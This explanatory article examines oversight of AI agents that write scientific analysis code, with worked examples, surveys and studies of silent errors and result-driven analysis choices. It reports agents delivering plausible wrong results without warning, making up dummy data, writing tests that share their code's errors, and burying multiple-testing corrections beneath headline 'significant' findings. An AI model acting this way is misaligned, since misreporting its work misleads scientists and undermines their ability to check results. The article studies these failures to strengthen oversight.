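# Human oversight of AI-written code in science when users check results instead of code

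## How conversation-first research systems work

Scientists increasingly have AI systems write their research code, including scripts that clean data, fit models and draw figures, and in some laboratories the commands that control instruments. Human oversight of that code means the checking people do before they rely on its output. Scientists who write their own analysis code know something about how it works, but those who ask for an analysis in ordinary language may never look at the code, and then have to judge the work from the resulting plot or table.

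Conversation-first research systems use agents. An agent is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text and code) that works in a loop with tools such as a file editor, a command line or an instrument's control software until a task is done. The user states goals and changes in ordinary language, and the agent writes and runs the code in the background.

There are two basic ways to check such a system's work. Code review here means checking an analysis by reading its source code, whoever does the reading; software companies usually use the term only for reading by a colleague. Outcome review means checking an analysis by its plots, tables, numbers and summaries, without reading the code. A person can do both, but conversation-first systems make it easy to do only outcome review, so it matters how well outcome review works on its own.

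### One request, from file to figure

Suppose a materials scientist has measured how strongly a thin film absorbs light at each wavelength. She gives the agent the instrument's data file and types a request to correct the baseline, fit the peak near 550 nanometres, and return a figure and a table. *Owl·AuraID 1.0* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical session with its laboratory agent similarly. The details that follow are invented, but any agent has to go through the same steps.

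The agent first inspects the file. The model issues a command that prints the opening lines, and the printed text goes back into the model's input. The text might be, for example, twenty lines of instrument settings followed by two columns of numbers. The scientist may see a short notice that the agent is reading the file, but she doesn't see which column the agent has taken for wavelength or what units it has assumed.

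Next the model writes a script, usually in Python. The script treats the measured absorbance *y* at wavelength *x* as a sum of three parts:

*y*(*x*) = *b*(*x*) + *A* · exp(−(*x* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²) + noise

Here *b* is the baseline, a slowly varying background from scattered light and instrument drift. The middle term is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped peak with height *A*, centre *μ* and width *σ*. The script estimates *b*, subtracts it, then searches for the values of *A*, *μ* and *σ* that minimise the squared differences between curve and data. Her request left most of this open, including whether the baseline is a straight line or a curve, how far from the peak the background begins, and how to treat readings where the detector was saturated. Each choice is a line or two in the script, and she sees none of them unless she opens it.

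Then the agent runs the script, which crashes because it tries to read the instrument settings as numbers. The error message goes back to the model, which rewrites the script to skip those lines. On the second run, the fitting routine stops without finding a solution. The model narrows the range of wavelengths and tries again, and the third run finishes. This cycle of acting, reading the result and acting again is called the agent loop. It makes agents useful because few analyses work the first time. But it also hides the crashes and warnings from which a person running the script would have noticed something odd. The scientist may see only a progress message, or a collapsed log that she has little reason to open.

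One of those repairs could have ruined her result. Suppose the true peak has a height of 1 and a *σ* of 20 nanometres, on a flat background of zero, and the script draws its baseline as a straight line between the two ends of the chosen range. If the ends are 60 nanometres either side of the centre, the subtraction removes about 0.01 from the peak. If they are only 30 nanometres either side, the line joins two points on the flanks of the peak, where the absorbance is still 0.32, and the fit gives a height of about 0.7.

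The researcher finally receives a figure with a smooth curve close to the data points, a table of the peak's centre, height and width, and a sentence or two of summary. If the figure shows the raw spectrum with the baseline, a spectroscopist may well notice that the baseline cuts through the peak. The mistake is much harder to notice if the figure shows only the corrected peak, and the agent chose which version to draw unless the researcher specified one. A misplaced baseline like this would be a silent error, a mistake that lets the code finish normally and return a plausible but wrong result.

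She can keep asking for changes, and with each request the agent repeats the loop, sometimes changing work she has already approved. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) describes an agent that modifies the script for step 2 of a project without alerting the researcher. The result of step 8 depends on that script and is now out of date, but nothing on the researcher's screen shows this.

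### Owl-AuraID

Deng and colleagues, who work at institutes in Shenzhen, Hong Kong, Dalian and Suzhou, presented Owl-AuraID in March 2026. They designed it for characterisation laboratories, which measure the structure and composition of materials with instruments such as electron microscopes, spectrometers and X-ray scanners. It is built on a standard coding agent that can read, create and change files in a project folder, run commands, call models from different suppliers, and loop until it has completed the task. The main difference is the user interface. Tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are designed for people who are comfortable inspecting and debugging code. Deng and colleagues deliberately played down code editing in Owl-AuraID and replaced it with conversation.

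Deng and colleagues give two reasons for this design. First, much of the work in these laboratories happens in the instrument makers' own software, which often has buttons and menus but no programming interface, so an agent confined to the command line cannot use it. Second, the intended users are instrument operators and materials researchers with experimental goals, and making them edit source code would add "unnecessary cognitive and operational burden". The first reason supports letting an agent operate software through the screen, but it has no bearing on whether users should see the analysis code. The second is relevant to that question, but it concerns only editing. A system could spare users all editing and still show them the twelve lines that define a baseline. Deng and colleagues also describe the resulting procedures as transparent, which is true in the sense that a script exists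 and someone could open it.

Owl-AuraID stores what it has learned as two types of skills. A skill is a procedure or script that an agent can call again in later tasks.

Analysis-script skills come from sessions like the one above. The researcher describes the steps, the agent writes a script with standard scientific libraries and runs it on real data, and the researcher looks at intermediate results and plots and asks for refinements. Once the script passes review, the system packages it with a definition of its inputs and outputs and a list of the software it needs. Later tasks then call the script directly instead of generating a new analysis. As described, the review is based on the script's results, so a wrong baseline range that the researcher missed once would be applied to every later spectrum.

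The other type of skill operates vendor software through the screen. An expert carries out the procedure while the system records mouse actions, keystrokes and the resulting changes on the screen. The system then turns the recording into a workflow with adjustable parameters, checks of the software's state, and branches. A skill for a scanning electron microscope, for example, might make accelerating voltage, working distance and magnification adjustable but keep the menu navigation and focusing steps fixed. A skill can also include an experienced operator's rules of thumb as conditions, such as continuing to collect an X-ray spectrum while the preview looks noisy and stopping early once it looks clean.

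Deng and colleagues use demonstrations because they found that agents without them were "often unreliable and far from deployment-ready" on unfamiliar instrument software. Putting manuals into the prompt did not solve the problem, because procedures run to dozens of actions and a few difficult transitions account for most failures. Retraining the model for each new instrument would take more data and computing than a laboratory can spare. Laboratories can also import skills from public repositories such as GitHub, so the person relying on a procedure may never have met its author or seen its code.

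The two types of skill can work in sequence. A screen-operating skill makes a measurement and exports the data, an analysis skill fits the peaks, and the fitted values can inform the next measurement. A wrong value can therefore affect what the instrument does next, so instruments need their own safeguards.

The work is persuasive evidence that such a system can be built and used with many instruments, although the number of instrument categories is ten in the abstract and five in the chapter on operating them. Deng and colleagues report no error rates, user study or safety evaluation. They say the system reads infrared spectra with "expert-level accuracy" but give no measurement of it. Readers can't tell from the paper how often Owl-AuraID would give a materials scientist a wrong peak height, or how often she would notice.

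Commercial products have moved in the same direction. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic (2026) introduced Claude Science, a research workbench that combines commonly used scientific tools and packages with access to computing resources. The company advertises that the workbench produces "auditable artifacts", so a person who wants to check how a figure was made at least has something to inspect.

### Who reads the code

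Scientists can work this way with any coding agent if they ignore the code. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, named this habit "vibe coding" in 2025. *Feeling the vibe*, an account by Argonne National Laboratory of a hackathon at the American research centre, quotes his advice to "forget that the code even exists". People soon used the phrase for all programming with agents. *Vibe Coding*, an entry on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, argues for distinguishing the two, because a vibe coder does not look at the code and therefore needs no programming skill.

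Three kinds of user differ in how they can oversee the code. The first can read the code and does. She will probably find the line that sets the baseline range and can ask whether she would have chosen that range. The second can read the code but doesn't, often because of a lack of time. Barnes points out that an agent can produce thousands of lines in minutes, and that validating them can take days or weeks. This user can still open the script when a figure looks strange. The third cannot read the code. If a figure looks strange, he can ask the agent to explain its work, ask a colleague, or request the analysis again. If the figure looks fine, he has no other way of his own to check how the script produced it. The same person can be all three in a week, reading a short Python script on Monday and accepting a long one in an unfamiliar language without reading it on Thursday.

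Little is known about how many scientists fall into each group. The best evidence on habits comes from *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), which analysed 506 written accounts from researchers who program, nearly all in the United States. Each respondent described one recent use of an AI tool and how they decided the output was acceptable.

| Check mentioned in the account | Share of accounts |
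|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected printed output or data | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |

An account could mention several checks, but people leave things out of survey answers, so the true shares may be higher. The survey dates from July and August 2025. Most respondents named ChatGPT as their main tool and only 1.4% named Claude Code, so the results mainly describe people who get code from a chatbot and run it themselves. O'Brien and colleagues did not tie the answers to particular model versions.

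Two findings from O'Brien and colleagues' survey still apply to agents. First, the checks people reported varied little with programming experience. The median respondent had programmed for six years, so most could presumably have read the code, yet four in five accounts do not mention doing so. Skipping the code therefore seems common even among people who program, and the survey included no one else. Second, running the code was by far the most popular check, which meant starting the program and seeing that it produced no errors. An agent has already done this and fixed any crashes before the user sees anything, so a user who keeps this habit from chatbots is repeating a check that the script was almost certain to pass.

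The survey does not represent scientists who do not program, and they have the most to gain. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) observes that most scientists have no deep training in programming but can now describe a script in plain language and get serviceable code in minutes. Rosemarie Wilton, a molecular biologist at the Argonne hackathon who does little coding in her work, wanted to automate her data processing and quickly got the commands she needed. "For a coding novice, it's really quite amazing," she told Argonne National Laboratory.

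### How widespread the practice is, and what scientists gain

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Researchers with typically male names were twice as likely to use agents as those with typically female names, and those at top universities were 40% more likely than those elsewhere. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), published in December, reports that regular use of coding agents among the quantitative social scientists it surveyed rose from 20% in March to 40% in October.

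Figures for the sciences as a whole are less specific, because they count AI of every kind. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google, surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that nearly half use some form of AI every day. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use, so analysis code made up less than half. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. The logs do not record what they did outside the chat window with the other two thirds.

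Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all sell these tools. *Scientific Software in the Age of Vibe Coding* (2026), a peer-reviewed article with no such stake, draws on surveys and focus groups of scientific programmers and likewise reports that the tools are rapidly becoming part of everyday work. It also warns that rising use will strain the existing ways of keeping scientific software rigorous. None of these sources measures how many people use an agent without ever reading its code. The adoption figures give only an upper limit on that number within the populations surveyed.

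The clearest benefit is that scientists can do work that was previously out of reach. Eli Rotenberg, a senior scientist at the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility in California, used vibe coding to parse data from his instruments and to run theory code that he had not been able to run before, according to the facility's *A World of Vibe Coding Opportunities at the ALS*. The proteomics researcher Jesse Meyer told The Analytical Scientist in March 2026 that he had built a working data-analysis application in under ten minutes for less than two dollars, using four prompts and no handwritten code. He does not expect such programs to replace his field's established tools, but he values being able to make software so specific and short-lived that nobody would otherwise have written it. This benefit complicates oversight, because a program made for one afternoon has had none of the outside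 scrutiny that established tools have received over years.

The other gain is time. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues estimated that they saved nearly seven hours a week by using AI and put most of that time back into research. Their estimate covers AI of all kinds, and they also reported spending substantial time verifying the AI's output.

In a randomised trial starting in March 2026, Anthropic gave 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents two months of free access to Claude Code, and followed them and a control group for six months. The group with access used AI more for data cleaning (34% against 25%), analysis (42% against 35%) and robustness checks (39% against 28%), which test whether a finding survives changes in method. They started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is short for a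 paper in the social sciences, so the extra projects may yet turn into publications. The result would also fit Barnes's suspicion that verifying code may be replacing writing it as the bottleneck for finishing a project.

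## How faulty analysis code produces plausible results

### Benign, loud and silent errors

The misplaced baseline in the absorption example was a silent error, but many coding mistakes are easier to notice or do no harm. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) sort their simulation agent's mistakes into three kinds by their consequences. A benign error departs slightly from the request but leaves the result valid. A loud error crashes the run or gives an obviously impossible result. A silent error gives a believable but wrong result. The time step setting in molecular dynamics can produce all three.

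A molecular dynamics simulation calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny step forward in time, and repeats this up to millions of times. Suppose a user asks an AI agent for steps of 2 femtoseconds (1 femtosecond, or fs, is a millionth of a billionth of a second). If the agent sets 1 fs instead, the error is benign, because the simulation needs twice as many steps but the physics is still correct. A 3 fs step causes a silent error, in which the program finishes but the thermodynamic results are wrong. A 10 fs step causes a loud error, in which the simulation crashes.

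A little arithmetic shows why the silent region lies between the harmless one and the crash. With the usual integration method and a time step *τ*, a vibration with true frequency *ω* runs in the simulation at a different frequency *Ω*:

sin(*Ωτ*/2) = *ωτ*/2

A carbon-hydrogen bond vibrates about once every 11 fs. In the simulation, the vibration is about 1% too fast with a 1 fs time step, 6% too fast with 2 fs and 19% too fast with 3 fs. Beyond roughly 3.5 fs, the simulation becomes unstable and the atoms fly apart. These limits differ between materials. For many settings in analysis code, a moderately wrong value is likewise harder to notice than a wildly wrong one.

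Agents probably raise the share of silent errors further, because they repair most crashes before the user sees them. Park and colleagues' full-length test fits this. They asked their system, Paimon, 30 times to compute how fast lithium ions diffuse through a liquid battery electrolyte. Paimon ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, and a committee of AI critics reviewed each stage. Twenty-two runs had no errors, four had benign errors, four had silent errors and none had loud ones. A single GPT-5 agent with the same knowledge and tools had 17 acceptable runs, 12 with silent errors and one with a loud error.

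The wrong answers were often close enough to the right one that few users would reject them on sight. In a staged version of the test without the critics, 17.8% of the runs that reached the last stage failed it but reported a diffusivity within a factor of two of the reference.

The written procedure called for a longer simulation if *R*², the quality of a straight-line fit, fell below 0.97. In four of the full-length runs, *R*² fell just short of this threshold and Paimon reported the diffusivity anyway. Park and colleagues counted the error as benign in the three runs where Paimon also reported that the fit was inadequate and recommended a longer run, and as silent in the fourth, where it gave no such warning.

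Park and colleagues write that only inspecting the script can catch a silent error. Their claim is reasonable for the outputs an agent delivers by default, but asking for a different plot can sometimes expose the error, as it could with the baseline.

### A cohort that lost 184 eyes

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) documents silent errors in unusual detail. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital used a published analysis of 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. The original analysts had released their data and code, so the researchers could compare an agent's numbers with the published ones.

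Between February and July 2026, the investigators ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three Anthropic products: Chat, Code and Cowork, which gives the agent the most freedom. They tested three levels of instruction in each product and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 27 runs. In nine runs, the model only proposed research questions. In another nine, it wrote its own analysis plan from a brief clinical aim and carried it out. In the last nine, it carried out the investigators' plan.

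The cohort is the set of eyes that meet the conditions for entering an analysis. For the main outcome here, the question is how long those eyes take to reach good vision, meaning at least 70 letters on a standard eye chart. The hazard *h* is the rate at which eyes that have not yet got there do so at time *t*. The standard Cox model writes it as

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) · exp(*βx*)

where *h*₀ is a baseline rate and *x* is, for example, the eye's starting vision in units of five letters. The hazard ratio is exp(*β*). The published value of 1.434 means that an eye starting five letters better reaches the target at 1.434 times the rate of an otherwise similar eye. Concordance measures how well the model ranks eyes. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the eye that the model expects to improve sooner really does. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and the published model scored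 0.749.

All six Chat and Code runs that wrote their own plan had 5,794 eyes in the cohort instead of 5,978. Their code used a strict inequality (< or >) where the published analysis includes the cut-off (≤ or ≥), which excluded 184 eyes. One Cowork run got the same count.

The main result did not reveal this error. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, whichever cohort it used. Removing a small share of a cohort usually changes the median little. The lost eyes were 3.1% of the cohort, and even if they had all been the fastest to improve, removing them would have moved the midpoint only to about the 51.5th percentile of the original group (ignoring eyes whose follow-up ended early).

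The error had little effect on the median, although the cohort size in a paper's first table would still be wrong. It could do more harm in a study where many patients are exactly at a cut-off, such as a minimum score on a scale that clinicians record in whole numbers.

The repeated error is more worrying than the 184-eye discrepancy. A careful scientist might run an analysis three times and be reassured when the results agree, but here agreement showed only that the model had made the same choice each time. When the researchers asked the model about the published study without giving it any files, it correctly gave the cohort size as 5,978, but its analyses still reported 5,794.

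### A better score and an inverted conclusion

Some runs contained errors that affected their conclusions. The table compares some of these runs with the published analysis on the outcome of reaching 70 letters.

| Analysis | Eyes in cohort | Hazard ratio for starting vision | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 5,978 | 1.434 per five letters | 0.749 |
| Code, own plan (all three runs) | 5,794 | 1.075 per letter | 0.749 |
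| Cowork, own plan (second run) | 5,978 | 1.329 per five letters | 0.668 |
| Code, supplied plan (second run) | 5,978 | 1.436 per five letters | 0.753 |
| Cowork, supplied plan (second run) | 5,809 | 1.261 per five letters | 0.867 |

The ratio of 1.075 per letter is correct, since 1.075 raised to the fifth power is about 1.44. But clinicians in this field expect the ratio per five letters, and a reader who misses the unit would mistake a 43% difference for a 7.5% difference. The 1.329 comes from a model that adjusts for the number of injections each eye received, an adjustment the agent's own plan had ruled out. Injections accumulate during treatment, so adjusting for them can remove part of the effect of starting vision from the estimate.

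The analysis in the last row has the highest concordance but is the worst of the five. The agent wrote it in Python, while the published analysis used R. This kind of analysis splits each eye's history into intervals, with one data row per interval, so that a variable such as the injection count can change over time. The agent's code split the histories far too often, producing 83,088 data rows compared with 35,949 in the published analysis.

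The researchers say concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867 because of the extra splitting and differences between the Python and R libraries. This can happen, for example, if the calculation treats rows as separate eyes. It then compares many more pairs, and rows from early and late in treatment may be easy to rank. A user comparing outputs would have preferred this run, because a higher concordance normally means a better model.

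The same run also produced a hazard ratio in the wrong direction for a second outcome, how long an eye keeps vision of at least 70 letters. The written summary described better starting vision as "paradoxically associated with shorter duration" of good vision and gave a confident clinical interpretation.

The researchers consider errors in such text undetectable without expert code review. That seems too strong for the claim that better eyes lose good vision sooner, which an ophthalmologist would probably question. The researchers themselves recommend checking for biological plausibility. But clinical intuition doesn't help a reader judge whether a concordance of 0.867 is correct.

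The researchers rated eight of the 17 written summaries fully satisfactory and seven as having minor issues. The other run with a clinically meaningful error produced nearly the right hazard ratio for starting vision (1.427), but reported that one drug was superior for reaching 70 letters, when the published analysis had found no such effect.

This was a pilot with one agent and one dataset, which people had already cleaned. The reference analysis also had faults. Several of its variables violated the Cox model's assumption that hazard ratios stay constant over time, and its code treated eyes from the same patient as independent. A run that matched 1.434 therefore agreed with the published analysis but was not necessarily correct. None of the original runs tested the Cox model's assumption. When the researchers later asked for such diagnostic checks, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18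 runs.

### How often failures look normal

The eye study shows how silent errors arise but covers too few runs to estimate how common they are. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) counted them on a larger scale in *Fail Loudly*. They audited DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly verifies and revises its plan, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. The 1,054 tasks came from three public collections, one of which uses files from fields such as astronomy, archaeology and biomedicine.

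DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of these (69.8%), it delivered a wrong result that looked normal and reported no failure. In another 84 it delivered nothing usable, and the remaining 91 failed in other ways.

Silent errors account for 69.8% of failed runs, 38.4% of all 1,054 tasks, and 41.8% of the 970 tasks for which the agent delivered something. The last figure matters most to a user who has a result but doesn't know whether the run succeeded.

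That figure leaves out partly wrong answers that earned some credit, because Yan and colleagues examined only runs that scored zero. It may also count some correct findings presented in the wrong form, because one of their categories is "wrong output". The figure also comes from an inexpensive model. When Yan and colleagues switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DS-STAR's score on the collection of scientific files rose from 0.484 to 0.530, compared with 0.768 for human experts. Yan and colleagues did not publish a count of silent errors for GPT-5.6 Luna.

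### Where the mistakes enter

Yan and colleagues assigned each silent error one main cause. Wrong scope or selection, meaning the wrong data for the question, affected 17.6% of the results DS-STAR delivered, and wrong transformations of the data affected 12.4%. Wrong calculations, wrong outputs and fabricated data together affected another 11.8%.

Mistakes of scope can be ordinary. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) includes examples of a query that groups records by the wrong field and one that selects patients by visit date when the question concerns diagnosis date. In another example, the agent explains that it excluded trial accounts, but the query it ran includes them, so a user who reads the explanation carefully becomes more confident in a wrong number.

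The data can also be incomplete before the analysis begins. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of software tools for biology agents, gives the example of a database service that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then describes as "the records". Averages and plots from a tenth of the data can look normal, but they can be badly unrepresentative if the service sorts its records by date or name.

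Transformation errors corrupt data that were correct at the start. In one DS-STAR task, the agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying how the rows matched, so the software paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and returned a table of 25 rows instead of five. In another case, an agent joined two tables and the software dropped a whole year because one table had no entry for it. Neither operation raises an error. The over-split intervals in the Moorfields study are also transformation errors.

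In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro attempt each of three stages of a Higgs boson analysis 219 times. Data preparation failed most often, 93 times, and the largest group of those failures, 41, came from scripts that left every data weight at zero. A weight scales a recorded or simulated event to the number of collisions it represents. A file of zero weights can still have the right shape, so the error may go unnoticed until someone adds up the weighted events.

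With the right data in the right shape, an agent can still apply the wrong formula. Park and colleagues asked an agent running on GPT-5-mini to write 100 scripts for tracking lithium ions in a liquid. The diffusivity *D* comes from how far the ions wander from their starting points **r**(0) over a time *t*:

*D* = ⟨|**r**(*t*) − **r**(0)|²⟩ / 6*t*

A script that corrects for drift should subtract the movement of the whole liquid. In 99 of the 100 scripts, the agent switched on an option that subtracts the average movement of the lithium ions alone, which removes part of the motion the script was supposed to measure. Park and colleagues suspect that the agent confused this option with a separate instruction that removes the momentum of the system's centre of mass. The mistake almost disappeared when a stronger model marked the relevant passages in the software manual.

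Ecologists found that an AI agent made formula errors despite detailed instructions. Brown and colleagues published the test in Fish and Fisheries in 2026, and a team member describes it in Seascapemodels' *AI agents can create convincing ecological models*. They gave the agent three modelling tasks, with specifications several pages long, and ran each task ten times with each of four model versions: Claude Sonnet 4.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two variants of the open model Kimi K2. One task was a yield-per-recruit analysis, which estimates the catch a fishery can expect from each young fish entering the stock. Both Claude models repeatedly applied natural mortality to the youngest age class, contrary to the specification.

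A simplified version of that mistake shows why a plot wouldn't reveal it. If natural mortality is *M* per year and the script applies it one extra time at the start, the number of fish at every later age is multiplied by exp(−*M*). With *M* = 0.2, the estimated catch, which fishery managers use, is 18% too low at every level of fishing. The curve still has the same shape and peaks in the same place.

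Other runs produced attractive growth curves but used the wrong method for the confidence intervals. The ecologists had also deliberately left a routine check for collinearity out of the specification to see whether any agent would add it. Predictors are collinear when they rise and fall together, so the model can't separate their effects. No agent made the check, and the predictors were strongly collinear. Reviewing each line of code for errors would not have revealed the problem, because the code for the check was missing.

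Some results come from dummy data, placeholder values that the agent made up. In the particle-physics logs, 23 of the 175 failures across the three stages involved dummy data, and another 36 came from missing intermediate files. The two may be related, because an agent can get a script running again by making up a stand-in for a missing file, but the counts don't show how often that happened. If the placeholder values are realistic, a plot of them looks like a plot of measurements. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues caught the dummy data by comparing every output with a reference solution, which a scientist doing new research doesn't have.

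Agents also tend to supply a number when they have good reason not to. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on data services that return well-formed but wrong values. The agents still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of runs after being warned that it had failed a consistency check. When a short prompt allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the rate of wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%, although it was still 59% with some models. Much of the behaviour therefore seems to come from a default of always answering, which a user can partly change.

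Faulty code can pass an error message along as data, and a later step can then report it as a finding. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system that ran scheduled jobs, one of which searched hundreds of notes for themes. A malformed character in a scraped page cut off a request to the model, and the server returned an error. The program wrote error messages to the same channel as its data, so they ended up in the file of extracted themes. A language model then analyzed that file for patterns and produced a confident account of a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. Sending error messages to a separate channel fixed the problem.

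Four of the 22 incidents were of this kind. They come from one person's system and involve no science, so they aren't evidence of how common such errors are in research. But a scientific agent that collects results from many files and then summarises them has the same structure. The "paradoxical" eyes in the Moorfields run arose in a similar way, when the model produced an explanation to fit the output of a bug.

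### Which errors shrink in newer models

As models improve, basic misreadings of the task seem to disappear first. In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions about datasets from five sciences and labelled the first error in each wrong answer. Small, older models often picked the wrong variables, with rates above 30% for two versions of Meta's Llama 3. Stronger models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made far fewer errors of scope or variable choice. They still made mistakes, mostly in choosing or applying a method and in describing how variables relate. GPT-5.4 answered 94.75% of the purely descriptive questions correctly, 52.75% of those about causes and 34.5% of those asking for predictions.

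Labelling only the first error leaves any later ones uncounted. A weak model that picks the wrong variable, for example, may also have used the wrong method. The rates may therefore understate how much the stronger models improved on methods.

Shi and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with the DS-STAR audit, where wrong scope was the most common silent error. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. Shi and colleagues supplied the dataset with each question, whereas an agent like DS-STAR may have to find the right files and rows itself. Better models may therefore keep making scope errors when users leave the choice of data to them, as most users of conversation-first systems do.

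It would help if the remaining errors at least became easier to notice. When Park and colleagues upgraded their agent to GPT-5.4 for a difficult simulation of copper deposition, experts graded five of its scripts and found two loud errors and no silent ones. But five scripts are a small sample, and the weaker models' main mistake on that task, a misplaced deposition region, was already loud. The lack of silent errors may reflect the task more than the model.

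In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) tested more recent models in November, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The models wrote code for 17 problems in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. The best model wrote correct code in 87.1% of trials when it worked from a detailed specification and could not run its code. When Claude Opus 5 could run and revise its code, it had an estimated 96.5% chance of writing at least one correct program in three attempts, but a 77.1% chance of getting all three right. Extra attempts therefore help only if the user can tell which program is correct.

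The agents in this test checked their own work before submitting it, and many still submitted wrong code. Hamdi and colleagues ran six models in two agent set-ups, for 1,020 runs in all, and studied 249 in which the agent submitted an incorrect program. In 73.1% of these, the agent's tests did not cover enough of the problem. In 70.3%, the agent relied on generic consistency checks, which a wrong program can easily pass. For example, the forces on a simulated beam can balance even if the beam has the wrong stiffness.

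In 28.5% of the failed runs, the tests contained the same error as the code. If an agent uses the same wrong formula to write the code and to calculate the expected answer, the code's output will match that answer. The user then receives a wrong result with a truthful report that all tests passed.

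## How choosing analyses by their results biases findings

An agent can mislead a user even when every script it writes is correct. Most datasets allow many reasonable analyses. An agent can try dozens of them in minutes, and the agent or the user may then keep the one with the most appealing result.

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code data on the behaviour of 100 people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported that people with more education had fewer monthly leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real relationship, and scientists usually call a result significant if the value is 0.05 or less. If Kucharski had asked about education and leisure in advance, 0.019 would have been moderately good evidence. But the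 agent tested every pair, and ten variables, for example, would form 45 pairs, among which chance alone would produce about one correlation that strong.

### How repeated tries add up

A null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect. A test at the 5% level wrongly rejects a true null hypothesis one time in 20. If an agent runs *k* independent tests of true null hypotheses, the chance of at least one false positive is

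1 − 0.95^*k*

This is about 40% for 10 tests, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50.

Different analyses of the same data are rarely independent. Two regressions that differ in one minor control variable usually agree, so the second adds little chance of a new false positive. If the test statistics follow a normal distribution and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive in 10 tests is about 29%, compared with 40% for independent tests. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 13%. Correlation slows the growth in false positives as tests are added, but an agent can easily offset this by running more tests or switching to a different outcome or subgroup.

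The agent can bias a finding even if it runs only one test. If it plots employment by age, notices a difference among teenagers and then tests only teenagers, it has used the data to choose the test.

### Agents asked for a compelling finding

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often current agents report false positives under mild pressure. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect, each with 2,000 participants. The data included nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, each measured twice. They asked the agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study and let it choose the outcome, participants and regression details.

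| Model | Simulated trials in which it reported a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% |

A single test chosen in advance would have given about 5%. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's scripts on new data with no effect, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, so the scripts themselves were sound. Luna must also have searched beyond the 18 outcome measurements, because testing each of them once would give a false positive in at most 90% of trials (18 × 5%), no matter how the tests are correlated.

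Most of the agents disclosed their searches somewhere. Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, typically more than 300 by their own count. Luna did so for 58%. But depending on the model, only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings gave the corrected p-value in their opening, and no agent returned it as the headline figure. A user who reads only the first paragraph and looks at the plot would usually miss the correction.

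In another test, Gunsilius and colleagues gave an agent data from a famous 1994 study of fast-food jobs in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage, and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding". The agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, declined, explaining that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It had still looked about 30 times, but it told the user so. Sonnet recognised the study in 18.7% of its runs, though disguising the data made no significant difference to how it chose. The same model reported false positives in 74% of the simulated trials, so its refusal on one task is weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

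The wording of a request also affects whether a model complies and what result it reports. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models refuse requests that breach research integrity, models refused less often when the requests were more covert. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, varied the wording over 4,946 runs on three datasets, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. The prompts ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging a search for supporting analyses. Between these extremes, the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. An AI auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest pressure and 23% of those with a neutral prompt, but the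 wording still shifted the results among the runs it approved.

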